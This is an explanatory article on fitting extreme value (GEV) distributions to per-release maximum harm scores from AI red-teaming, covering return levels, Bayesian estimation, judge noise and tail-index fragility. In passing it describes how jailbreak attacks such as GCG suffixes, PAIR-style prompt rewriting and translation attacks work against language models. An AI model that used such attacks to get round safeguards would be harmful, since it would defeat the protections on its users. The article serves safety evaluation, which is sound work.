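# Forecasting the worst harm scores of future AI releases with block-maxima extreme value models

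## The question and the extreme value theory behind it

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a dataset. Hydrologists use it to estimate how high a river might rise in a century when they have only a few decades of records, and insurers use it to estimate losses larger than any they have yet paid. One of its standard methods, block maxima, divides a record into blocks of equal size, usually years, and fits a probability distribution to only the highest value from each block.

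People who test AI systems could borrow the method by treating each release of a model as a block. A release is one version of a model with its safeguards, as the evaluator tested it. Suppose an evaluator has tested twelve releases from one developer, making m attempts on each. Some attempts are plain harmful requests and others are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Each response gets a harm score, with higher scores for more harmful responses, and the evaluator keeps only the highest score for each release, the per-release maximum. The developer plans ten more releases, and the evaluator must say how high the worst score among them could be.

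If all 22 releases are alike and independent, then by symmetry the highest score is equally likely to come from any of them (ignoring ties), so the chance that one of the next ten beats all twelve so far is 10/22, or about 45%. This calculation doesn't estimate how far a new record might exceed the old one, which is probably what the developer cares about most. For that, the evaluator needs a model of the upper tail of the scores.

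### Which worst case

AI evaluators use "worst case" for at least three quantities. One is the worst response to a single prompt. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, taking the most probable word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 sampled responses per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once.

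Another is the worst prompt one model receives in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define "worst-query risk" as the highest elicitation probability among n prompts from a given source. They want to forecast it for a large deployment from a small test, for instance to judge from 100 failed jailbreaks whether any of 10,000 would work. The model stays the same and only the number of prompts grows.

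The evaluator with twelve releases wants to estimate the worst score across releases. Each of the twelve scores is already a maximum over prompts and responses, and the uncertainty is now about models that may not exist yet. The data are also far scarcer, because the evaluator can't generate more past releases, whereas Jones and colleagues could generate 100,000 prompts for each dangerous substance in their misuse tests.

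As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit an extreme value distribution to per-release maxima of AI harm scores. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, review earlier work on rare events in language models. In some of that work the randomness comes from the prompts and in some from the sampling of responses, but they describe none in which it comes from differences between releases. Three other papers are closely related. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimates how heavy the tail of toxicity scores is within each of four models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) deals with forecasts of a single model's highest risk scores across many tasks. Jiao, Gao and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, fit the family of distributions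 used for block maxima, but to response lengths. Any case for the method therefore has to rest on general theory, results from single models, and what researchers know about how releases differ.

### The distribution of a maximum

Let F(x) be the probability that one attempt on a release scores x or below. The maximum M of m attempts stays at or below x only if every attempt does. When the attempts are independent their probabilities multiply:

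P(M ≤ x) = F(x)^m

Angell and colleagues use the same rule for the worst of n new prompts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exceeds a given score. The maximum of 1,000 attempts then stays below that score with probability 0.999^1000, about 0.37, and exceeds it with probability 0.63. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the probability of exceeding it falls to 0.39. An evaluator can easily mistake one rate for the other, and raising F to a high power turns a small error in F into a large error in the maximum's estimated probability of exceeding the score.

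Extreme value theory avoids this problem by describing the maximum directly, without knowledge of F. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which several mathematicians developed between 1927 and 1943. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a compact modern statement. Let M be the maximum of m independent draws from one distribution. Suppose there are constants a_m > 0 and b_m such that, as m grows, the distribution of (M − b_m)/a_m converges to a limit that is not concentrated on a single point. Then, up to a shift and a change of scale, that limit is a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

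One fact from calculus, that (1 − c/m)^m approaches e^(−c), is enough to produce an example of each.

- If the chance of scoring above x is e^(−x), an exponential tail, then P(M ≤ x + ln m) = (1 − e^(−x)/m)^m, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)). This is the Gumbel type.
- If the chance of scoring above x is x^(−α) for x above 1, a power law, then P(M ≤ m^(1/α)·x) = (1 − x^(−α)/m)^m, which approaches exp(−x^(−α)). This is the Fréchet type.
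- If scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, then P(M ≤ 1 − x/m) = (1 − x/m)^m, which approaches e^(−x). The maximum closes in on the ceiling of 1, and this is the Weibull type.

The rescaling in each line shows how the maximum changes with more testing. With ten times as many attempts, the typical maximum rises by ln 10, about 2.3, under the exponential tail and grows by a factor of 10^(1/α) under the power law. When scores are spread evenly, the gap between the typical maximum and the ceiling shrinks to a tenth.

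A single formula covers all three types, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. In the form that Padoan and Rizzelli (2022), in *Empirical Bayes inference for the block maxima method*, use, with ξ in place of their γ, it reads

G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) } for ξ ≠ 0

G(x) = exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/σ] } for ξ = 0

where the square bracket in the upper line has to be positive. The location μ fixes where the maxima lie. Whatever the other parameters are, G(μ) = e^(−1), so about 37% of maxima fall below μ. The scale σ measures how far they spread, and the tail index ξ sets the type.

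When ξ = 0, the distribution is Gumbel, and large maxima become rarer at an exponential rate. A familiar use is setting thresholds for river floods. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) follows the European Flood Awareness System's practice of fitting a Gumbel distribution to annual maximum flows.

A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, which has a heavy tail and no upper bound. Insurance and banking losses tend to behave this way, and one claim can outweigh all the others in a portfolio. The variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2, and the mean is also infinite when ξ ≥ 1.

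When ξ is negative, the distribution is of the Weibull type, and no maximum can exceed its upper endpoint, μ − σ/ξ. Summer heat is an example. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) applies GEV distributions to simulated air temperatures, and its authors argue that the GEV approximation works at modest sample sizes partly because temperature extremes are bounded.

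The theorem restricts what the limit can be if one exists, but it doesn't guarantee that one does. Harm scores can easily fail this condition. The judge model that Angell and colleagues used returns only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If a release has any chance of scoring 1, enough attempts will make its maximum exactly 1, leaving no spread to model.

### Return levels

Engineers usually report a fitted GEV distribution through its return levels. The T-release return level is the score that a single release exceeds with probability 1/T, and T is the return period. *Extremes of solar spectral irradiance in the SORCE/XPS record* (2026) has the formula for blocks of days, and with one block per release it becomes

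z_T = μ + (σ/ξ)·{ [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 } for ξ ≠ 0

z_T = μ − σ·ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)] for ξ = 0

The table below uses invented values, μ = 5 and σ = 1 on an open-ended harm scale, and changes only the tail index.

| Tail index ξ | Upper endpoint | 10-release level | 100-release level | 1,000-release level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 0 | none | 7.3 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | none | 7.8 | 12.5 | 19.9 |

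The three rows differ by about one point at ten releases and by more than eleven at 1,000. But an evaluator with twelve maxima would struggle to tell the three distributions apart, because most of those maxima fall where the distributions look much the same.

Despite its name, the 100-release level will probably be exceeded at least once in 100 releases, because it is the level that each release has a 1/100 chance of exceeding. If p is the chance that one release exceeds a level, the chance of at least one exceedance in T independent releases is 1 − (1 − p)^T, the formula that *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) gives for structures with a planned lifetime. With p = 1/100 and T = 100, this chance is 63%. For large T and p = 1/T, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) gives a 37% chance of no exceedance, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 6%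 of three.

Flood experts have struggled with the same confusion for years. The US Geological Survey's (USGS) *100 year flood* defines the term as a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and points out that ten inches of rain last year do not rule out ten inches this year. USGS's *floods recurrence intervals and 100 year floods* says the agency's hydrologists are now moving to "1-percent annual exceedance probability" because the older terms do not refer to the number of years between floods.

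An evaluator who wants a 95% chance that none of the ten planned releases exceeds a level needs one that each release exceeds with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.51%. With the invented numbers above, this level, roughly the 195-release level, is 10.3 if ξ = 0 and 14.4 if ξ = 0.2, compared with 10-release levels of 7.3 and 7.8.

### Prior and posterior

The evaluator does not know μ, σ or ξ, and twelve maxima are too few to estimate them precisely. A Bayesian analysis represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the parameters. It starts with a prior, which expresses what the evaluator thinks plausible before looking at the data, and then shifts probability towards parameter values that better fit the observed maxima. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the probability density of the data given the parameters.

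In a toy example, μ = 5 and σ = 1 are known, and ξ is −0.2, 0 or 0.2, each with a prior probability of one third. A release then has a maximum score of 9. The GEV density at 9 is 0.0016, 0.0180 and 0.0279 for the three values of ξ, and rescaling these to sum to one gives posterior probabilities of 3%, 38% and 59%. This one release cuts the probability of ξ = −0.2, the value that implies a low ceiling on scores, from 33% to 3%.

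The forecast for the next release averages over the remaining uncertainty about ξ. The chance of a maximum above 10 is zero under ξ = −0.2, 0.7% under ξ = 0 and 3.1% under ξ = 0.2. The weighted average is 1.2% using the prior and 2.1% using the posterior. Averaging the whole distribution of a future maximum with the posterior weights gives the posterior predictive distribution. Real analyses let all three parameters vary continuously, so the average cannot be calculated by hand. Padoan and Rizzelli use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw parameter values at random in proportion to their posterior probability.

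### Two layers of assumption

All of this assumes that the block maxima follow a GEV distribution exactly and that they are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) states both assumptions.

The GEV assumption requires the m scores within a release to behave like many draws from a single distribution, with m large enough for the limit to be a fair approximation. Automated red teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, can violate this assumption when each attempt builds on the last success. Eshra and colleagues note that such searches find extreme failures but do not show how probable those failures are. Even with random sampling, the GEV form is only an approximation at finite m. Padoan and Rizzelli explicitly treat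 it as a wrong but useful model and warn of bias when the blocks are too small relative to the number of blocks.

When the total amount of data is fixed, an analyst has to trade block size against block count. Larger blocks leave fewer maxima and so noisier estimates, while smaller blocks make the GEV approximation worse. Here each release is a block, so there are only twelve, but the evaluator can make them larger by running more attempts per release. The number of attempts, m, has to be the same for every release because μ and σ depend on it. Running more attempts can reduce the bias from the GEV approximation, but not the noise from having only twelve maxima.

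The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does not justify assuming that the maxima of different releases are iid. In the textbook setting, Padoan and Rizzelli divide n = mk independent draws from the same distribution F into k blocks, so the k maxima are automatically iid. Each language model release i, however, has its own score distribution F_i, and its maximum follows F_i(x)^m. Even if the theorem held perfectly for every release, the evaluator's twelve maxima could come from twelve different GEV distributions, and a mixture of these need not be a GEV distribution. Independence is equally doubtful, since a developer normally builds each release on the previous one and fixes the problems found in the last round of tests. More attempts per release improve the approximation within each block, but they do not make the thirteenth release more like the first twelve.

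## Choosing the harm score and what counts as one release

A release's maximum harm score depends on the model, the scoring method, the number of attempts and the exact system tested. If any of the last three changes partway through a series of twelve releases, the maxima will shift even when the models are equally safe. The evaluator has to settle all three before fitting a GEV distribution.

### Which number to record

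The most direct choice is a graded score. A judge, usually another language model, rates each response on a scale such as 1 to 5, and the evaluator keeps the highest rating. But judges disagree mostly about the responses that matter for a maximum. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack by GCG, an algorithm that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. All eight evaluators counted 918 responses as failed attacks and ten as successes. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled as successes. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one judge's 1–5 ratings, 4.6% of attacks succeeded if a 3 was enough, and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

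Every release needs the same judge model, with the same version and instructions. An evaluator who has kept the old responses can rescore them all with one judge.

A second option is the attack success rate. This is an average, so each release has only one value and no maximum to take, unless the evaluator calculates a rate for each topic or attack method and keeps the highest. The term also covers different quantities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. The first attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful.

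The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives separate figures for the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. Outside biology and chemistry, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could find a working attack in most scenarios. *The Great Pretender* (2026), by contrast, counts a request as broken only if all attempts succeed. The share of broken requests then falls as testers make more attempts, so it is not useful for measuring the worst case.

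The third option is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt. It can separate releases that look identical in a quick test, such as one whose worst prompt works once in 1,000 tries and another whose worst prompt works once in ten. However, measuring small probabilities directly requires sampling each prompt many times. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities, which outside testers often can't see.

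Testers who have to sample need many responses per prompt. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that if each prompt is run only once, a single failure to refuse makes the estimated worst-case refusal rate zero. They instead sampled each prompt repeatedly and calculated a posterior distribution for its refusal rate. On 100 harmful prompts, they found a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one less than 2% of the time.

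Even with repeated sampling, the highest estimate tends to be too high. Suppose 100 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 5%, and the evaluator samples 20 responses to each. There is an 80% chance that at least one prompt will produce four or more harmful responses, which gives an estimate of 20% or higher. The evaluator can remove this bias by sampling the top few prompts again and using only the new responses.

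### Which system counts as one release

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt and the sampling settings as part of the system under test. A sampling setting can have a large effect on the maximum even when it barely affects the average. In one experiment, they put 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models under 49 different sampling configurations. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose steadily with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of producing a harmful response to a small one.

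The same reasoning applies to safeguards such as filters on inputs and outputs. With safeguards on, the maximum describes the worst response a user could get from the product, while with them off it describes the worst the model could produce if the safeguards failed or somebody copied the weights. Both are reasonable to forecast, but the two maxima have different distributions, so they don't belong in one series. If the evaluator tested the early releases only without filters, the later ones need a test without filters too.

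Minor updates are harder to deal with, partly because outsiders may not know about them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, leaves out proprietary models partly because their developers often update or withdraw them without notice.

Suppose the twelve releases are four major versions, each with two small patches. If the patches change nothing relevant, the evaluator has tested four systems three times each. The twelve maxima then contain only four draws of the variation between versions, and a model that treats them as twelve separate draws will produce a forecast that looks more precise than it is. Merging each version with its patches leaves four blocks of 3m attempts each.

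The definition of a release also sets the unit of the forecast, since "the next ten releases" could mean a few months of patches or several years of major versions. One workable rule is to count a new release whenever the developer changes the weights or safeguards enough to repeat its own safety tests. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the scores, because otherwise they may be tempted to count a patch as a release only when its harm score is high.

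### More attempts, higher maximum

Suppose the maximum of m attempts follows a GEV distribution G with parameters μ, σ and ξ. With c times as many attempts, the new maximum is the highest of c such maxima, so its distribution is G(x)^c. When ξ = 0,

G(x)^c = exp{ −c·exp[−(x − μ)/σ] } = exp{ −exp[−(x − μ − σ ln c)/σ] }

This is another Gumbel distribution, with a location higher by σ ln c. For other values of ξ, the new parameters are

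location: μ + σ(c^ξ − 1)/ξ

scale: σc^ξ

and ξ itself does not change. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, give these formulas and base a test of block size on them. If the blocks are large enough, the maxima of larger blocks should move as the formulas predict. In their Californian wind data, a GEV distribution fitted to daily maxima implied 50-year gusts far above the record of 92 mph, while fits to longer blocks roughly agreed with one another on more moderate values. An evaluator who has kept every score, and not only the maxima, can run the same check by grouping the attempts within each release.

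For example, a score s between 0 and 1 can be converted to the logit scale, ln[s/(1 − s)], which has no upper or lower limit. If the location μ is 1, the scale σ is 0.5 and the shape ξ is 0, ten times as many attempts raise the location by 0.5 × ln 10, from 1 to 2.15. Converted back to the original score, the location rises from 0.73 to 0.90, although the AI model has not changed. If ξ is 0.2 instead, the location rises to 2.46 and the scale grows to 0.79. If ξ is −0.2, the location rises to 1.92, the scale shrinks to 0.32 and the upper endpoint stays at 3.5.

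An evaluator who made 1,000 attempts on each of the first six releases and 10,000 on each of the last six would see an apparent serious decline in safety. A filter can make safety appear to improve. If it blocks nine in ten harmful responses, regardless of how harmful they are, this has the same effect as making a tenth as many attempts. The location falls by 1.15, even though the responses that still get through are as harmful as before.

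When the numbers of attempts differ but are known, the evaluator can correct for the difference. Simpson and Northrop (2025), in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*, give each block its own location and scale by setting c in the formulas to the fraction of the full block that was observed, which adds no parameters. They show the effect of missing data with 50 simulated blocks of 365 draws from an exponential distribution. After they deleted half the draws at random, the fitted location fell by 0.75, from 5.87 to 5.12, close to the theoretical drop of ln 2 (about 0.69). The fitted tail index stayed at 0.15.

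The correction assumes that attempts are missing for reasons unrelated to the scores. Testers break this assumption if they stop at the first success or spend extra days on a release that already looks weak.

### Searches and fixed prompt sets

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent. Jones and colleagues nearly met this condition by sampling their queries independently from a generator with one fixed instruction. Most red-teamers instead read the model's response, change the prompt and try again. Automated attacks such as PAIR do the same, using a second language model to rewrite the prompt. The 50th attempt in such a search depends on the first 49 and is usually more dangerous than the earlier ones.

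Extreme value theory can handle some dependence. Belzile and Davison describe the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, such that m dependent draws have roughly the same maximum as θm independent ones. If each new idea for a jailbreak arrives as ten nearly identical rewordings, θ is about 0.1, and 10,000 attempts are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. But this result holds only for a stationary sequence, whose behaviour doesn't drift over time, and a search that learns is meant to improve over time.

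As a result, the number of attempts is a poor measure of the effort behind an adaptive search. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story. On the model Vicuna, with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, rewriting beat the story attack by 32 percentage points. When they cut rewriting to one search of five rounds and allowed the story attack five responses, rewriting lost by 50 percentage points. They changed the response limits and the number of searches together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

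The evaluator can avoid this problem by treating a whole search as a single attempt. The evaluator runs the search with a fixed budget, records its best score, wipes the attacker's memory and starts again. The restarts are then independent, and m is the number of restarts. This suits automated attackers better than people, who remember what worked in earlier searches.

Another common practice is to run one fixed set of prompts on every release. Here the responses may well be independent, but they don't come from one distribution. With n responses to each of J prompts,

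P(M ≤ x) = F₁(x)^n × F₂(x)^n × … × F_J(x)^n

where F_j is the score distribution for prompt j. One bad prompt can dominate the product. In the GPT-4o mini test by Kher and colleagues, a prompt that the model almost never refuses would probably supply a failure every time, whatever happened on the other 99. Sampling more responses explores the same J prompts more thoroughly and can't find a worse one outside the set.

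A fixed set is still useful for comparing releases, because every release is tested on the same prompts. For extreme value work, it is better to draw a fresh random sample of prompts from one large source for each release and collect one response to each prompt.

### Noise in the judge

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because the top response tends to be one that the judge overrated. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in earthquakes at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, where the recorded magnitudes have errors with a standard deviation of about 0.1 to 0.3. Small earthquakes are more common than large ones, so more events lie just below any high threshold than just above it. Errors equally likely to go up or down therefore move more events above the threshold than below it.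 Ignoring the errors makes estimates of the tail biased and falsely precise.

A simple model shows how much this could inflate a maximum. Suppose the true scores have an exponential upper tail with scale σ, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error ε with mean zero and standard deviation τ. For a high score x,

P(recorded score > x) ≈ P(true score > x) × E[e^(ε/σ)] = P(true score > x) × e^(τ²/(2σ²))

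This has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by e^(τ²/(2σ²)), and it raises the location by τ²/(2σ). In the worked case with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, an error of τ = 0.5 raises the location to 1.25, and an error of τ = 1 raises it to 2, as if the evaluator had made 7.4 times as many attempts. Converted back from logits, these locations are 0.78 and 0.88, compared with 0.73 without error. If the true scores have an upper limit, the measured scores won't show it, because normal errors can be arbitrarily large.

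Judges also make gross mistakes. If a judge gives its top score to one harmless response in 1,000, then 1,000 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one top score, and 10,000 almost certainly will. Nguyen and colleagues found an example among attacks that translate a request into a less common language. A check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a language model judge counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

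*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most relevant test of automated judges. It collected human labels for more than 6,000 responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. Judges would do better on ordinary responses, because many of those are plain refusals, but the maximum harm score always comes from a flagged one. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false positives. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

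Judge errors can also create differences between releases. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected recorded rate is

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the recorded rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. A new release with a different writing style could shift the judge's errors in this way.

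One remedy is to score the top responses again and record the second score, since random errors rarely repeat. The second score should come from people or from a very different judge, because a similar judge is likely to repeat the first one's errors. The result may be slightly too low, because the worst response might not be among those rescored, but that bias is probably smaller than the one it replaces.

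### Scores with a ceiling

Many harm scores have a fixed maximum, and some, like those from Angell and colleagues' judge, take only a few values. Counts are also a problem. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) shows that the maxima of binomial counts, such as the number of successes in 20 tries, have no useful limiting distribution. The same is true of Poisson counts, even though they have no upper bound.

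Coarse rounding is easier to fix. Belzile and Davison treat a recorded 7 as a true value somewhere between 6.5 and 7.5 and use the probability of that interval when fitting the GEV distribution. *Discrete Extremes* (2017) instead proposes distributions designed for discrete data. Neither approach helps if all twelve maxima equal the top grade. That could easily happen, because one 0–10 judge in the study by Wan and colleagues gave mostly zeros and tens.

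Continuous scores can also cluster near the ceiling. Zhou used Detoxify, a classifier that gives each text a probability of being toxic. It scored a violent scene from a story at 0.9956, a football fan's rant at 0.9951 and a quoted argument at 0.9978. When a noticeable share of scores clusters like this, the estimated tail index approaches −1, the value for a uniform distribution, as the threshold approaches the ceiling. That estimate reflects the classifier's scale and has little to do with how harmful the texts are.

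The same scores can also produce a false heavy tail. Suppose their logits have an exponential tail with scale σ, so that ξ = 0 on the logit scale. When s is small, its logit is close to ln s, and the chance of scoring above s falls like s^(−1/σ), a power law with ξ = σ. When s is close to 1, the chance of scoring within a distance y of the ceiling falls like y^(1/σ), which gives ξ = −σ. The same data can therefore look heavy-tailed at a low threshold and bounded at a high one. Zhou's estimates for the model Mistral-Nemo show this pattern, with ξ = 1.21 for the top 5% of scores and −1.01 for the top 1%.

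A transform that stretches the scale near 1 avoids much of this. Two examples are the logit and −log(−log p), which Jones and colleagues apply to elicitation probabilities.

| Probability | Logit | −log(−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −13.82 | −2.63 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

The logit and −log(−log p) are almost identical for scores above 0.9. Near 0, −log(−log p) squeezes tiny probabilities together, while the logit spreads them out. Both preserve order, so the same response remains the maximum, and a return level calculated on either scale converts back to a probability below 1. Neither can separate responses that the judge scored identically, and both turn a score of 1 into infinity. The tail index depends on the scale, so an evaluator should choose the transform before looking at the fit.

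### Zhou's test of tail-index estimates

Zhou's June 2026 study is the most careful test so far of whether a tail index can distinguish between language models. It uses peaks over threshold, which fits a generalised Pareto distribution to all scores above a high threshold instead of fitting a GEV distribution to maxima. Both methods estimate the same ξ (Patel and Schneider, *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*), so problems with estimating it in one are relevant to the other.

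Zhou gave 30,000 prompts to each of four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo), took one completion per prompt and scored it with Detoxify. The aim was to find two models with similar average toxicity and similarly bad worst tenths but different tail indices. Before the full run, Zhou set five conditions, or "gates", for any such claim:

- The two models' mean scores must be equivalent, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference inside ±0.10 on the logit scale.
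- The means of their worst 10% of scores must be equivalent in the same sense, within ±0.20.
- Each model must have at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test must not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
- The estimate of ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

A pair that passed all five also needed confidence intervals for ξ that did not overlap and estimates more than 0.10 apart.

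The first false result failed the sample-size check. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen with a copy that had random noise added to its inputs, and the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97. The difference of 0.28 looked large, and the goodness-of-fit test showed no problem, but each estimate used only 100 scores above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

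The second problem showed up in the goodness-of-fit test. On the original probability scale, the four models had tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the test rejected the fit for three of them. After the logit transform, the estimates were −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179, roughly zero or slightly negative, and all four fits passed. The threshold also changed from the top 5% of scores to the top 1%, so the transform may not explain the whole difference.

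The third false result depended on the threshold. Zhou compared the models on the logit scale at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their confidence intervals did not overlap, and they passed every condition except stability. No pair passed at the other four thresholds, so a study that tried only the 97th percentile could have published a positive finding.

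Zhou also gives a formula for the number of scores above the threshold that each model needs. The standard error of an estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, so to detect a difference Δξ between two models,

n ≥ 2(z_(α/2) + z_β)²(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)²

For a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the z values are 1.96 and 0.84. When ξ is near zero, n, the number of scores above the threshold, must be at least 15.7/(Δξ)². Detecting a difference in ξ of 0.20 takes 393 such scores, 0.10 takes about 1,570 and 0.05 takes about 6,280. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, that means 7,860, 31,400 and 125,600 prompts. These are minimums. In simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, Zhou's stricter rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

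The pilot's gap of 0.28 was unremarkable given the same standard error. With 100 scores per model and ξ around 0.8, the difference between two estimates of ξ has a standard error of about 0.26.

None of the six pairs of models passed. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough to compare, and their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. This is weak evidence that the tails are alike. The final fits used the top 1% of 30,000 scores, about 300 per model, which is fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500 and far fewer than the 1,570 in the formula. Zhou acknowledges choosing that threshold after seeing the data and describes the result as a failure to detect a difference of at least 0.10, not as proof that there is none.

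Zhou studies one dataset and four models, and does not claim that the logit is the best transform or that generalised Pareto fits are unsuitable for language models in general. The protocol has not yet accepted a genuine difference in real data, so there is better evidence that it rejects false findings than that it recognises true ones. A second scoring method, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model even though it had no ceiling. It gave its highest scores to odd text such as code fragments and website boilerplate.

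## Estimating the tail index from a few releases

An evaluator with twelve comparable maxima can estimate the location μ and the scale σ reasonably well. The tail index ξ is much harder to estimate, because it mostly concerns scores higher than any of the twelve. It also matters most for long-range forecasts, as the earlier table of return levels showed.

### The likelihood

The data enter the posterior through the likelihood, which is their probability density treated as a function of the parameters. Let y₁ to y_k be the maxima of k independent releases, and let zᵢ = 1 + ξ(yᵢ − μ)/σ. In the notation of Northrop and Attalides (2015), in *Posterior propriety in Bayesian extreme value analyses using reference priors*, the GEV likelihood for ξ ≠ 0 is

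L(μ, σ, ξ) = σ^(−k) × exp{ −Σ zᵢ^(−1/ξ) } × Π zᵢ^(−(1 + 1/ξ))

where Σ adds and Π multiplies over the k releases.

The formula applies only when every zᵢ is positive, and otherwise the likelihood is zero. So if ξ is negative, the upper endpoint μ − σ/ξ must be above the highest observed maximum. If ξ is positive, the same expression is a lower endpoint and must be below the lowest observed maximum. For example, if μ = 5 and σ = 1, a highest score of 9 rules out every ξ of −0.25 or less, and a lowest score of 3 rules out every ξ of 0.5 or more.

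Maximum likelihood, the usual alternative to a Bayesian analysis, picks the parameters with the highest likelihood, but because of these moving limits, no such parameters exist unless ξ is restricted. When ξ is below −1, the GEV density rises to infinity at the upper endpoint, so an analyst can make the likelihood as large as they like by moving the endpoint closer to the highest score from above. Bücher and Segers (2016), in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, avoid this by searching only a bounded region where ξ is above −1.

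The standard error formulas need a stricter condition, ξ > −1/2. They rely on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the likelihood responds to a change in the parameters. For μ, each maximum contributes (1 + ξ)²Γ(1 + 2ξ)/σ², where Γ is the gamma function. This is 1/σ² at ξ = 0 but goes to infinity as ξ falls to −1/2. Below that value, so many maxima fall near the endpoint that the error in estimating it from the highest one shrinks faster than the usual 1/√k. The estimate also no longer has a normal distribution. Bücher and Segers prove that the GEV family is smooth enough for the theory only when ξ > −1/2. They also found a gap in a 1985 proof by Smith that statisticians had long relied on, and supplied a full proof.

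An evaluator could easily run into this limit by fitting raw scores that cluster near a ceiling, as Zhou's toxicity scores did, and the standard errors would then be meaningless. Zhou's estimates on the logit scale were all well inside the range where the theory works.

### Standard errors for 12, 30 and 100 releases

Prescott and Walden worked out the full Fisher information matrix in 1980, and Huet and Prosdocimi (2026) restate it in *Orthogonal parametrisations of Extreme-Value distributions*. Inverting the matrix and dividing by k gives approximate variances for the three estimates. The resulting standard error of ξ is 0.57/√k at ξ = −0.2, 0.69/√k at ξ = 0, and 0.80/√k at ξ = 0.2.

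| True ξ | 12 releases | 30 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

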